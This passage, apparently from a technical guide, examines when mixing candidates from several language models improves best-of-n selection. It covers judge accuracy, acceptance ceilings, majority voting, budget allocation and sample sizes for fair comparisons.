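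Combining candidates and selecting among them can perform similarly on questions with a right answer. Over three runs of the seven benchmarks, Parulekar and colleagues found that a Mixture-of-Agents with their four models answered 70.3% of questions correctly, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote over the mixed pool, but used about twice as many tokens. They did not test Self-MoA, so they did not show whether repeatedly sampling the best of the four models would have done as well.

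### Choosing a partner

The best evidence about a possible partner is its record on the tasks that the current model fails. If both models have attempted the same labelled tasks, the earlier counting formula extends to any split between them. For a task that A solved in c_A of N_A attempts and B in c_B of N_B, the chance that n_A draws from A and n_B draws from B all fail is

(N_A − c_A choose n_A) / (N_A choose n_A) × (N_B − c_B choose n_B) / (N_B choose n_B)

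As before, coverage is 1 minus the average of this over tasks. The next table shows the earlier pilot, in which a model made five attempts at each of six tasks. It also includes two possible partners. The judge can read four candidates, so each partner would replace two of the current model's draws.

| Model | Correct out of 5 on tasks A to F | Average success | Coverage of the pool of four |
|---|---|---|---|
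| Current model alone | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 50% | 80% |
| With partner P | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 27% | 88% |
| With partner Q | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 33% | 70% |

Partner Q has the higher average, but it does poorly on the same tasks as the current model. Partner P is better on tasks E and F, where the current model is weakest. Six tasks are far too few for a real decision, because P's advantage depends on a handful of successes. A user who tries many partners should also test the winner on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

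The comparison should account for cost, as with the DeepSeek and Claude candidates in the first section. The pools should be equal in size if the judge's time is the main expense, and equal in price if generation is. The comparison should also include the current model with a new prompt.

When there are too many possible partners to test them all on labelled tasks, an unlabelled comparison can shorten the list. Tieman and Markou measured how much two models' texts have in common by compressing them. If x and y are two texts and C is the length of a text after compression, the distance is

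[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Here xy is one text followed by the other. If y repeats patterns from x, the two together compress to little more than the compressed size of one alone, and the distance is small. Two texts may also seem similar just because they use the same characters equally often. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the bytes of each text, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled distances did not explain.

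They calculated these distances from answers to 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how often pairs of 38 models gave the same wrong answers on ten other benchmarks. With embedding distance and accuracy held fixed, pairs that were farther apart by compression shared fewer errors. The rank correlation between compression distance and shared errors averaged −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) and was negative on all ten benchmarks. Agreement on wrong answers, corrected for chance, was 0.167 among the closest pairs and 0.086 among the most distant.

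A correlation of −0.22 is too weak to justify choosing a partner model by compression distance alone. The study also compared pairs of models without building mixed pools, and its measure of failure counts only identical wrong answers, which affect voting more than coverage. Compression distance is therefore best used to decide which models to include in a labelled pilot.

The company that made a model is an even weaker guide to which models to combine. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on only slightly more of their errors on Helm than models from different companies did, and Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish the correlations within model families from those between them. A second model from the same company may be a good addition if it has different tools or specialist knowledge, and a model from another company may fail on the same tasks as the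 first.

The right partner model also depends on how the user selects the output. With a reliable test suite, even a model that rarely succeeds can help if it solves tasks that the current one misses. With a majority vote, the partner has to make the right answer more common than the most common wrong one, which is much harder. If a judge scores the candidates, the pilot should have that judge choose from the mixed pool, because scores for different models' outputs may not be comparable.

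The user needs a new pilot whenever either model changes. When Iyengar tried to predict the coverage of the 175 software systems from a few of the oldest, every method gave estimates that were far too low, because the later systems were much stronger. An upgraded version of the current model may solve the tasks for which the user chose the partner, and the partner's candidates would then take places that would be better given to the current model's candidates.

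## How an imperfect judge limits the gain from variety

A varied pool leads to a better output only if the judge can tell which candidates are better. In the earlier example, replacing half of model A's draws with model B's improves the output with a perfect judge but worsens it with one that picks at random. Most judges fall between these two.

### The captured share of the possible gain

The captured share of the possible gain is a judge's improvement over a random pick, as a fraction of the improvement that a perfect judge would make:

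captured share = (quality of the judge's pick − average quality) / (best quality − average quality)

Each term is an average over tasks. For right-or-wrong tasks, the three quantities are selected success, single-attempt success and coverage. In the DEI experiment with software agents, the judge captured 7.7 of a possible 27.7 points, or 28%.

If scores are normally distributed, the captured share has a simple value. Suppose the candidates for one task have independent qualities with mean μ and standard deviation σ_w, and the judge's scores correlate with quality at r. A candidate whose score is z standard deviations above the average then has an expected quality of μ + rσ_w z. The highest of n scores lies m_n standard deviations above the average, so

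expected quality of the judge's pick = μ + rσ_w m_n

A perfect judge gets μ + σ_w m_n. The imperfect judge's gain over μ is r times the perfect judge's, whatever the number of candidates. Landesberg (2026) derives this result and compares it with real judges in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*.

The value of variety shrinks by the same factor. In the earlier example, with standard deviations of 8 points within a generator and 10 overall, drawing ten candidates from different generators instead of one raises the gain with a perfect judge from 12.3 points to 15.4, a difference of 3.1 points. With a judge that has r = 0.27, the difference is only 0.8 points. If the new generators are 2 points worse on average, switching to them still adds 1.1 points with the perfect judge but loses 1.2 points with the weaker one.

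This calculation holds r fixed. If the judge's errors stay the same size while the candidates' quality becomes more spread out, r rises from 0.27 to 0.33, and variety adds 1.8 points with the weaker judge, which is still not enough to offset a loss of 2 points. New generators may also differ in style or length, which can distract the judge and lower r.

### Task difficulty and ties

In this formula, r is the correlation among candidates for the same task. As with ρ, pooling tasks of different difficulty can make r look much higher.

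Landesberg measured both on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidates. Two came from Llama-3.3-70B with the same system prompt, one came from that model with a different system prompt, and one came from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5 scored every candidate from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores supplied with the data.

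The overall correlation was 0.47, which many developers would accept, but the correlation within prompts was only 0.27. The judge captured 21.0% of the possible gain and picked the best of the four candidates 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. When a prompt is hard, all four candidates tend to get low scores from both the judge and the reference, which raises the overall correlation but doesn't help choose among the four. The judge's ranking of candidates within prompts contributes only √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or 0.06, to the overall correlation of 0.47. A judge that couldn't rank candidates for the same prompt could still have an overall correlation of 0.41.

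Ties probably explain part of the gap between the 27% that the normal formula predicts and the 21% that the judge captured. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and it gave both candidates the same score in 67% of pairs from the same prompt, while the reference scores tied in 16%. When several candidates share the top score, the pick among them is random.

The formula fitted better in a comparison of five judges on about 500 of the prompts.

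| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

It also held on 512 mathematics problems with right-or-wrong labels, where the within-problem correlation was 0.30 and the captured share was 30%. It failed in a trial with four draws from a single model, where the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 but the captured share was only 2.2%. That trial had just 24 prompts, so the result may be due to chance. The reference scores in the main study only approximate quality.

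Including obviously bad candidates makes a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to the main comparison, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the captured share to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at ranking the original four.

Asking the judge to compare two candidates directly can break ties. On 7,000 pairs, this raised the captured share from 21.1% to 61.2%, though 500 of the pairs included an unhelpful response. But when the judge chose among four candidates by comparing all six pairs, the captured share fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40. The six comparisons also took more than twice as many tokens. The pilot should use the same judging procedure and number of candidates as the main run.

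### When the highest scores are the least reliable

According to the normal formula, extra candidates always help if r is above zero. In practice, they can fail to help when the judge gives its highest scores to a rare kind of wrong answer.

Suppose 40% of candidates are correct. The judge gives a 10 to 2% of the correct candidates and 4% of the wrong ones, a 9 to 50% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones, and a 5 to all the rest. Candidates that score a 9 are correct 77% of the time, but those that score a 10 are correct only 25% of the time. The top score is usually a 9 in a small pool but nearly always a 10 in a large one.

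| Candidates | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected success | 40% | 60% | 61% | 27% |

Iyengar proves that as the pool grows, the chance that the selected candidate is correct approaches the share of correct candidates among those with the highest possible score. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, reach a similar conclusion with a different mathematical model. If the judge's scoring rule differs enough from true quality, adding candidates beyond an optimal number makes the output worse. Their experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, using a small Mistral model as the judge, showed the same general pattern.

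This problem would show up in a plot of selected success against n, made using the real judge and the labelled pilot, but not in a plot of coverage, because coverage never falls as candidates are added.

### The acceptance ceiling

Some judges, such as test suites, only accept or reject. Suppose a generator is correct with probability p on a task, and the judge accepts a correct candidate with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The system submits one of the accepted candidates at random, and fails if there are none. Each candidate is correct and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted, whether correct or not, with probability s = tp + f(1 − p).

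An accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s, and at least one of n candidates is accepted with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Therefore

selected success = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ]

As n grows, the bracket approaches 1 and selected success approaches a/s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. More draws from the same generator cannot raise this ceiling. If the judge accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, the ceiling is 90% on a task that the generator solves half the time. On a task that it solves 2% of the time, the ceiling is only 16%, even though coverage approaches 100%. False acceptances therefore lower selected success most on the hard tasks where extra draws raise coverage most.

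With two generators, the formula has to allow for which one supplies the accepted candidates. Iyengar's method is to give every candidate a random number u between 0 and 1 and submit the accepted candidate with the lowest number, which is the same as picking one at random. For n_A candidates from A and n_B from B, selected success is

∫₀¹ [n_A a_A (1 − s_A u)^(n_A − 1) (1 − s_B u)^(n_B) + n_B a_B (1 − s_B u)^(n_B − 1) (1 − s_A u)^(n_A)] du

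The first product covers wins by A's candidates and the second covers wins by B's. In each, the powers give the chance that no other accepted candidate has a lower number.

In the earlier example, A solves type 1 tasks in 50% of attempts and type 2 tasks in 2%, while B solves each type in 10%. The table shows how often the selected candidate is correct across both types when the judge accepts 90% of correct candidates.

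| Wrong candidates accepted | Ten from A | Five from A and five from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 70% |
| 10% | 50% | 54% |
| 20% | 45% | 44% |
| 30% | 40% | 36% |

Coverage rises from 59% to 72% in every row. When the judge accepts 30% of wrong candidates, B's draws raise selected success on type 2 tasks from 6% to 16% but lower it on type 1 tasks from 75% to 57%. B produces many wrong candidates on the tasks that A already solved, and the judge often selects one of these instead of a correct candidate from A.

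Adding judges helps only if it increases correct acceptances by a larger factor than false ones. Iyengar tested this with eight language models as judges, sending each call to one of them at random and taking the majority verdict. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Moving from one call to nine raised the false acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% and the correct acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the success rate of the selected answers barely changed.

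On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised correct acceptances by 7%. With 64 candidates, the success rate of selected answers rose by 4.8 points. Judges can thus share errors, as generators do, to a degree that depends on the task.

### Comparing scores across generators

A judge may rank each generator's candidates well and still choose badly between generators. Suppose generators A and B each supply five candidates of the same average quality, and the judge ranks each set of five perfectly but gives B's candidates a large bonus for their style. The winner is always B's best candidate. Its expected quality is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of all ten, so the style bonus removes about a quarter of the possible gain. The loss is greater if B is the weaker generator.

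Such bonuses are plausible. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models used as judges favour their own outputs and certain positions in a list, and that reward models tend to favour attributes such as length. A program can reduce some of these effects by removing model names, giving all candidates the same layout and shuffling their order before the judge sees them. This blinding takes little computation, but a candidate's length and phrasing can still affect its score.

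A fixed test suite can also accept wrong programs from some generators more often than from others. Iyengar compared the original HumanEval tests with a more thorough set on programs from 17 models. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o, and this rate rose with the models' success rates (rank correlation 0.97). This is probably because a strong model's wrong programs fail only on unusual inputs that the original tests omit.

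A stronger generator may still have a higher ceiling overall, because it produces fewer wrong candidates. But suppose two generators each solve a particular task 10% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. If the tests also accept 1.5% of the first generator's wrong programs and 31% of the second's, the ceiling is 88% for the first and 26% for the second. A false-acceptance rate measured on one generator is therefore not safe to use for another.

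Reward models showed a similar effect at first. Iyengar used 19 of them to score MATH-500 answers from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With the same threshold for both generators, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's under 16 of the 19 reward models. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, and the count fell to 9 of 19, about what chance would give. The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher whether they were right or wrong, and separate thresholds corrected for this. A test suite that reports only pass or fail has no threshold to adjust, so its owner would have to add tests.

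A user can rank candidates from several generators by converting their scores into chances of being correct. The pilot gives the share of each generator's candidates that are correct at each score. If A's candidates with a score of 8 are correct 70% of the time and B's are correct 50% of the time, an 8 from A should rank above an 8 from B. Both generators need to attempt the same pilot tasks, or the conversion will confuse differences between generators with differences in task difficulty. Subtracting each generator's average score is a poor substitute because it also removes real differences in quality.

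Converting scores the same way for all generators does not help either. If the conversion keeps higher scores higher, it leaves every ranking unchanged. When Landesberg applied conversions of this kind to the five judges, their overall correlations rose by about 23% on average, but the captured share fell by 0.3 points.

### Votes reward agreement

A majority vote does not assess quality at all, so it can fail even when coverage is high.

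A theorem by Wang and colleagues states that, as the pool of candidates grows, the accuracy of a vote on a task approaches 100% only if the correct answer is the model's most probable answer, while coverage approaches 100% if the correct answer has any probability above zero. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the pool approaches its probability, so the most probable answer eventually wins the vote.

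More candidates can make a majority vote worse. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. A vote among three candidates is right 35% of the time, and a vote among five is right 32% of the time. With 101 candidates, the vote is right only about 2% of the time, although at least one candidate is almost certain to be correct.

In the MATH-500 log that Bay and Yearick analysed, coverage reached 88% but vote accuracy levelled off at 45%. So on 43% of the problems, the model had produced the correct answer but the vote returned a different one. The gap was smaller on GSM8K, where a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made 10,000 attempts per problem and reached 100% coverage and 87% vote accuracy.

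Varying the prompt replaces each answer's probability with its average over the prompts. This helps a vote if the prompts lead to different errors. Suppose two prompts each give the correct answer 40% of the time, but the first gives wrong answer X 45% of the time and the second gives wrong answer Y 45% of the time, and neither produces the other's error. With either prompt alone, a vote over many samples picks the wrong answer. With an even mixture of the two, the correct answer stays at 40% while X and Y fall to 22.5% each, so the vote picks the correct answer.

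Variety can also make a successful vote fail. Suppose one prompt gives the correct answer 50% of the time and a wrong answer, X, 40% of the time. A large vote with that prompt succeeds. Adding an equal number of candidates from a prompt that gives the correct answer 10% of the time and X 60% of the time changes the averages to 30% and 50%, so the vote selects X.

Wang and colleagues found that varied prompts did not consistently improve on plain sampling when a majority vote chose the answers on MATH, although similar prompts had raised coverage on the same benchmark. Their theorem shows only that greater coverage is not enough to improve a vote, so variety may still help in some cases. Bay and Yearick predict that temperatures and prompts that spread out the answers will raise the level at which voting stops improving. They propose a test with at least 200 problems and 256 attempts at each,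 but leave it to later work.

### The winner's score is too high

A candidate usually wins partly because it is good and partly because the judge scored it too high. Even if the judge's errors average zero over all candidates, they average more than zero among the winners.

Suppose each score is the candidate's quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. If r is the correlation between score and quality, then quality accounts for r² of the variance in scores, and on average only r² of the winner's lead over the mean score reflects higher quality. With ten candidates, a mean score of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the winner's expected score is 75.4. Its expected quality is 67.5 if r is 0.7, and 61.1 if r is 0.27.

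This bias can make variety look useful when it isn't. If a new set of prompts makes the judge's errors more variable without improving the candidates, the winning scores rise even though the selected output is no better. Comparing two pools by their winners' scores is therefore unreliable.

The same bias affects the choice of a generator in a pilot. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight configurations of one 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro, varying the temperature, the number of worked examples and whether the model reasoned step by step. The winner's measured accuracy exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by an average of 3.1 points when all eight answered the same 64 questions, and by 18.9 points when each answered its own set of eight. Testing every generator on the same tasks makes much better use of a limited number of labelled tasks.

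An independent assessment of the winner removes the bias because it does not repeat the errors that helped the candidate win. Running the same judge again would probably repeat its preferences for length or style, so the new labels, like those in the pilot, should come from a more reliable check, such as a careful reader who does not know the scores or the source. Labels for 100 randomly chosen winners estimate selected success to within about 10 percentage points, and 400 labels narrow this to about 5.

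In a mixed pool, the reader can also label the losing generator's top candidate on each sampled task. If A's top candidate is correct more often than B's on the tasks that B won, the judge is scoring B's candidates too generously relative to A's. Comparing A's winners with B's winners is not a fair test, because B's may be correct less often only because B wins on harder tasks.

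## Dividing a budget and testing whether variety pays

A budget can go to more candidates from the current model, candidates from a second model, or more judging. The best division depends on how often each model succeeds, how often they fail on the same tasks, and how often the judge is wrong. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, estimates these from a labelled pilot and then chooses a division.

### How SPLIT works

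1. Each model makes between 8 and 64 attempts at every pilot task. The log records whether each attempt is correct and what the judge decided about it.
2. For each model, SPLIT fits a beta distribution to the counts of correct attempts. For each pair of models, it estimates how closely their success rates follow each other across tasks.
3. It estimates how often the judge accepts correct and wrong candidates. If the judge can check the same candidate several times, it also estimates how often the verdicts repeat.
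4. For each allocation on a list, it works out how many candidates the budget buys. It then applies the accept-or-reject formula to thousands of simulated tasks drawn from the fitted distributions, which gives a predicted selected success.
5. It picks the allocation with the highest prediction and uses it on new tasks.

In step 4, suppose a model gets a share w of a budget B. If generating each candidate uses c of the budget and judging it takes k calls that use v each, the model can produce wB/(c + kv) candidates, rounded down.

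Iyengar tested the planner on public logs, including the 10,000 attempts per problem that Brown and colleagues collected. He used a random half of the tasks as the pilot, with 32 attempts each, and the other half as the test. Budgets ran from 4 to 256 units per task, where one unit is enough for one candidate from an 8-billion-parameter model. For MATH, he simulated a judge that accepts 90% of correct candidates and about 10% of wrong ones. For CodeContests, he used both a simulated judge and the contests' public tests. The table shows how many percentage points of selected success each method lost, on average, compared with the best allocation in hindsight.

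| Method | MATH, simulated judge | CodeContests, simulated judge | CodeContests, real tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| SPLIT, assuming independent errors | 1.69 | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| Always the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Equal mixture of all models | 16.73 | 3.62 | 2.33 |

The strongest model's loss on MATH comes mostly from small budgets. One candidate from Llama-3-70B takes nearly nine units, so using only this model with a budget of four yields no candidates and scores zero. With the same budget, SPLIT draws three candidates from an 8-billion-parameter model and solves 36% of the problems. At large budgets, the strongest model is close to the best choice. Using only the strongest model loses little on CodeContests because even the best allocation solves only about 3% of these hard problems with four units. Small budgets probably hurt the equal mixture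 too, since dividing four units among five models leaves each with too little for one 8-billion-parameter candidate.

Instead of submitting nothing, a sensible user would use the strongest model that fits the budget. Iyengar did not test this alternative, so the 12-point loss overstates SPLIT's advantage over what such a user would do.

Simple rules sometimes did as well as SPLIT or better. With the real CodeContests tests, SPLIT's lead over the strongest model was not statistically significant. When Iyengar changed the prices so that large models cost little more per token than small ones, always using the strongest model beat SPLIT by about half a point. A rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues, which increases the number of candidates faster than the number of judge calls as the budget grows, was slightly better than SPLIT on CodeContests with the simulated judge (0.78 against 0.82).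 The same rule lost 11.95 points on MATH, again because small budgets did not cover the cost of its chosen model.

The best amount of judging also varied. When language models served as judges and each call counted against the budget as one candidate, making one call per candidate lost only 0.10 points on MATH-500 but 2.58 on GPQA. Making nine calls per candidate lost 1.69 and 3.84. Nine calls improved selection on GPQA when the number of candidates was fixed, but generating more candidates was a better use of the same budget. For a software agent with only one attempt per issue, filtering the patches through a judge reduced the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and there were no others to replace them.

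SPLIT can choose a good allocation even when its forecasts are inaccurate. On MATH, its largest forecasting error across all allocations averaged 11.1 points, but most of that error was common to every allocation. If the forecasts for two allocations are both 8 points too high, SPLIT still ranks the two allocations correctly.

The paper is a preprint from October 2026, and the models in its main comparisons, such as Llama 3 and Gemma, date from 2024. The budgets also exclude the pilot, which for MATH required about 10,000 labelled candidates (64 problems, 32 attempts and five models). Labelling takes almost no effort when a program can compare answers with a key. If people have to label the candidates by hand, a pilot this large makes sense only before a very large run.

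### A small allocation by hand

In the earlier examples, model A solves type 1 tasks in 50% of attempts and type 2 tasks in 2%, while model B solves each type in 10%. Suppose generating a candidate costs 5 cents with A and 1 cent with B, and judging it costs another cent. A judged candidate then costs 6 cents from A and 2 cents from B, so 24 cents per task will buy four from A, twelve from B, or a mixture.

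The judge accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, and the system submits an accepted candidate at random. With four candidates from A, the chance of success is

type 1: 0.45/0.50 × (1 − 0.50⁴) = 84.4%

type 2: 0.018/0.116 × (1 − 0.884⁴) = 6.0%

The average is 45.2%. For two candidates from A and six from B, the two-generator formula gives the probability that the submitted candidate comes from each generator. On type 1 tasks, it comes from A 47.5% of the time and from B 44.9% of the time, and otherwise the judge accepts nothing. Accepted candidates on these tasks are correct 90% of the time if they come from A and 50% if they come from B, so the success rate is 0.475 × 0.9 + 0.449 × 0.5, or 65.2%. The same steps give 33.6% for type 2 tasks, so the average over the two types is 49.4%.

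| Pool for 24 cents | Perfect judge | Imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 from A | 50.8% | 45.2% |
| 3 from A, 3 from B | 61.1% | 48.8% |
| 2 from A, 6 from B | 67.8% | 49.4% |
| 1 from A, 9 from B | 71.3% | 48.0% |
| 12 from B | 71.8% | 45.4% |

A user with a perfect judge should spend the whole budget on the cheap model. With the imperfect judge, half of B's accepted candidates are wrong, so it helps to keep some of A's candidates. The three mixtures are within 1.4 points of one another, so even a rough estimate of the success rates would be enough to choose well.

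Now suppose the judge is a person with the same error rates, and each reading costs 55 cents. A judged candidate then costs 60 cents from A and 56 cents from B, so a budget of $2.40 buys four candidates from either model or any mix of the two. Four from A still give 45.2%. Replacing one with a candidate from B gives 44.7%, replacing two gives 42.3%, and four from B give 27.4%. B was useful mainly because it was cheap, and its low price hardly matters when reading is the main expense.

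### Stopping at the first acceptance

A fixed allocation gives easy tasks as much of the budget as hard ones. If the judge only accepts or rejects, a model's first accepted candidate for a task is as likely to be correct as any later one. Further draws from that model cannot improve the result, so the system can stop and use the remaining budget on tasks where the judge has accepted nothing.

Suppose A makes up to ten attempts at each task, stopping when the same imperfect judge accepts a candidate. If the judge accepts each candidate with probability s, the average number of attempts is (1 − (1 − s)¹⁰)/s, which is 2.0 for type 1 tasks and 6.1 for type 2 tasks. Over 100 tasks, half of each type, stopping early saves about 595 of the 1,000 attempts. About 15 tasks remain unresolved, nearly all of type 2, and the saved attempts are enough for about 40 more at each of them.

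If those attempts come from A, the success rate of the selected candidates rises by only about 2 points, because on type 2 tasks 16% of A's accepted candidates are correct. If they come from B with the same budget, it rises by about 7 points. The second model is most useful after the first has failed, as the condition for useful mixing implies.

Iyengar simulated this approach on CodeContests, using each problem's measured success and acceptance rates. Stopping at the first acceptance gave about the same selected success as the fixed plan at 5% to 25% lower cost. When the system also spent the savings on unresolved problems and chose the model for each new attempt, selected success rose by an average of 0.56 points (95% interval 0.30 to 0.80). Most of the gain came from stopping early, and switching models added a statistically insignificant 0.19 points. Most of the unresolved problems were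 too hard for every model in the pool, so extra attempts had little chance of solving them.

A judge who gives scores needs a different stopping rule, because a later candidate may score higher. One rule, from Weitzman's search model, is to stop when the expected improvement is less than the penalty for drawing another candidate. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the best so far is 75, one more draw improves the best score by about 0.3 points on average. *BEACON* (2025) applies this idea to a reward model's scores. It estimates their distribution for each request as the candidates arrive, so it stops sooner when the candidates are all alike. With equal computation budgets, a similar method in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) beat a fixed number of candidates in over 54% of comparisons under most of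 the penalties tested, where 50% would mean the two methods were equally good.

### Designing a fair test

A planner's prediction still needs to be tested on new tasks. The test should compare the varied pool with the best single model, using the same total budget, tasks and judge for both. The main outcome should be selected success.

Methods that use the same amount of compute can generate different numbers of candidates. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) count the compute used for generation, judge calls, discarded candidates and deciding when to stop. Discarding a finished candidate doesn't recover the compute used to generate it. They recommend reporting waiting time separately, since generating candidates in parallel can use more compute without taking longer.

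Gains can disappear when methods are compared at equal token use. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested seven methods for improving a model's reasoning on two benchmarks with two small models. It compared each method with a majority vote over as many repeated samples as the same number of tokens allowed. No method beat the vote in any of the four pairings of model and benchmark, and in six comparisons the method did significantly worse. Nguyen and colleagues gave five open models a fixed token budget to either debate one another or vote. Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly better in 0.5%.

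The user should tune the single-model baseline as carefully as the varied pool, using the pilot to choose its model, prompt, temperature and number of candidates. Both should use the same selection method. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compared a program that varies the number of samples by prompt with a fixed eight samples, using the same rule to pick the answer in both cases. If the rules had differed, a gain from a better picking rule could have been mistaken for a gain from dividing the budget better.

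The labels need the same safeguards as in the pilot. Coverage and the average success rate of single candidates are also worth recording, because they help explain the result. If coverage rises but the success rate of the selected candidates doesn't, the judge is missing the new correct candidates.

### How many tasks the test needs

When two systems attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one gets right and the other gets wrong show which is better. A task scores +1 if only the varied pool's output is correct, −1 if only the baseline's is, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average score is the gain in selected success, δ. If a share d of tasks score +1 or −1, the variance of a single score is d − δ².

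Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of tasks needed as

N = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

The value 1.960 sets the significance level at 5%, so a test of two equally good systems reports a difference one time in twenty. The value 0.842 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a real gain of size δ. For a gain of 3 points when the systems differ on 10% of tasks, the calculation is

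N = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0009) / 0.0009 ≈ 865

A common variant of the formula gives 870 tasks, because it uses the slightly larger variance d for the significance part. We would then expect the systems to differ on 87 tasks, with the varied pool right on about 57 of those and the baseline right on about 30.

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks, and doubling the share of tasks on which the systems differ roughly doubles the number needed. If the systems differ on 10% of tasks, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 310 tasks and a 1-point gain about 7,850. If they differ on 20%, a 3-point gain takes about 1,740.

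The pilot can provide an estimate of d, which is often larger than expected because even two runs of the same system differ on tasks that it solves about half the time. Averaging several complete runs of both systems on each task reduces this noise, but it does not replace testing on more tasks.

Many published comparisons are too small to detect the gains that variety is likely to bring. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes two methods that differed on 35 of 200 questions. With 80% power, the smallest gain that comparison could detect was 8.3 points. Parulekar and colleagues tested a mixed pool on 1,619 questions, and it beat the best single model by 1.0 points. A test of that size could reliably detect a 1.0-point lead only if the two systems differed on no more than about 2% of the questions.

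McNemar's test is the usual significance test for this design. It compares the number of tasks that only the first system got right with the number that only the second got right. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compared variants of the test and found that the standard and mid-p versions had clearly more power than the exact conditional version that some software offers.

Sample-size calculators built for two separate sets of tasks can give the wrong number when the tasks are shared. Kotawala shows that a natural way of adjusting the results of three common calculators for shared tasks gives half the number needed, 515 instead of 1,028 in one example. Related tasks also carry less information than unrelated ones. In a ranking of ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably, and the count rose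 to six after allowing for similarity among questions on the same subject. A test on software issues from a few repositories would need a similar correction.

### Comparisons that mislead

Giving the varied pool more candidates is the easiest way to make variety look useful. In the earlier mixing example, ten draws from model A give 59% coverage, five from A and five from model C give 57%, and five from A alone give 53%. Someone who compares the mixed pool with the five draws from A will see a gain of nearly 4 points and may credit it to variety, although five more draws from A would have raised coverage more.

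A weak baseline has a similar effect. The mixed pool of Parulekar and colleagues leads the best single-model pool by 1.0 point, but it leads the average one by nearly 5.

Some comparisons report perfect selection as if a user could achieve it. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 candidates for each of 186 competition mathematics problems from 2025 and 2026, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and three reasoning settings of gpt-oss-20b. Coverage was between 73% and 95%, but selected success was 8 to 16 points lower when a language model without access to the answers picked the winner. Using a judge that sees the correct answer also overstates what a user could achieve. On an earlier set of 120 problems, such a judge reached 89% with one Qwen model's candidates, while a vote reached 78%. Hariri and colleagues present the 89% only as a diagnostic, because nobody has the answer key in real use.

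A user who tries many mixtures and reports the best test score can also overstate the gain. Suppose 20 mixtures are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each has a different result from it on 10% of 400 tasks. Chance alone gives each measured gain a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will appear to gain about 3 points. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* may show this effect. When the researchers chose models using scores on all 1,000 chat questions, the top two models together scored 25.6% on those questions and the best single model scored 23.8%. When they chose models on training questions and scored them on separate test questions, the pair and the single model both scored 23.8%. The different questions may explain some of the change, but a user should rely only on the second comparison to predict results on new questions.
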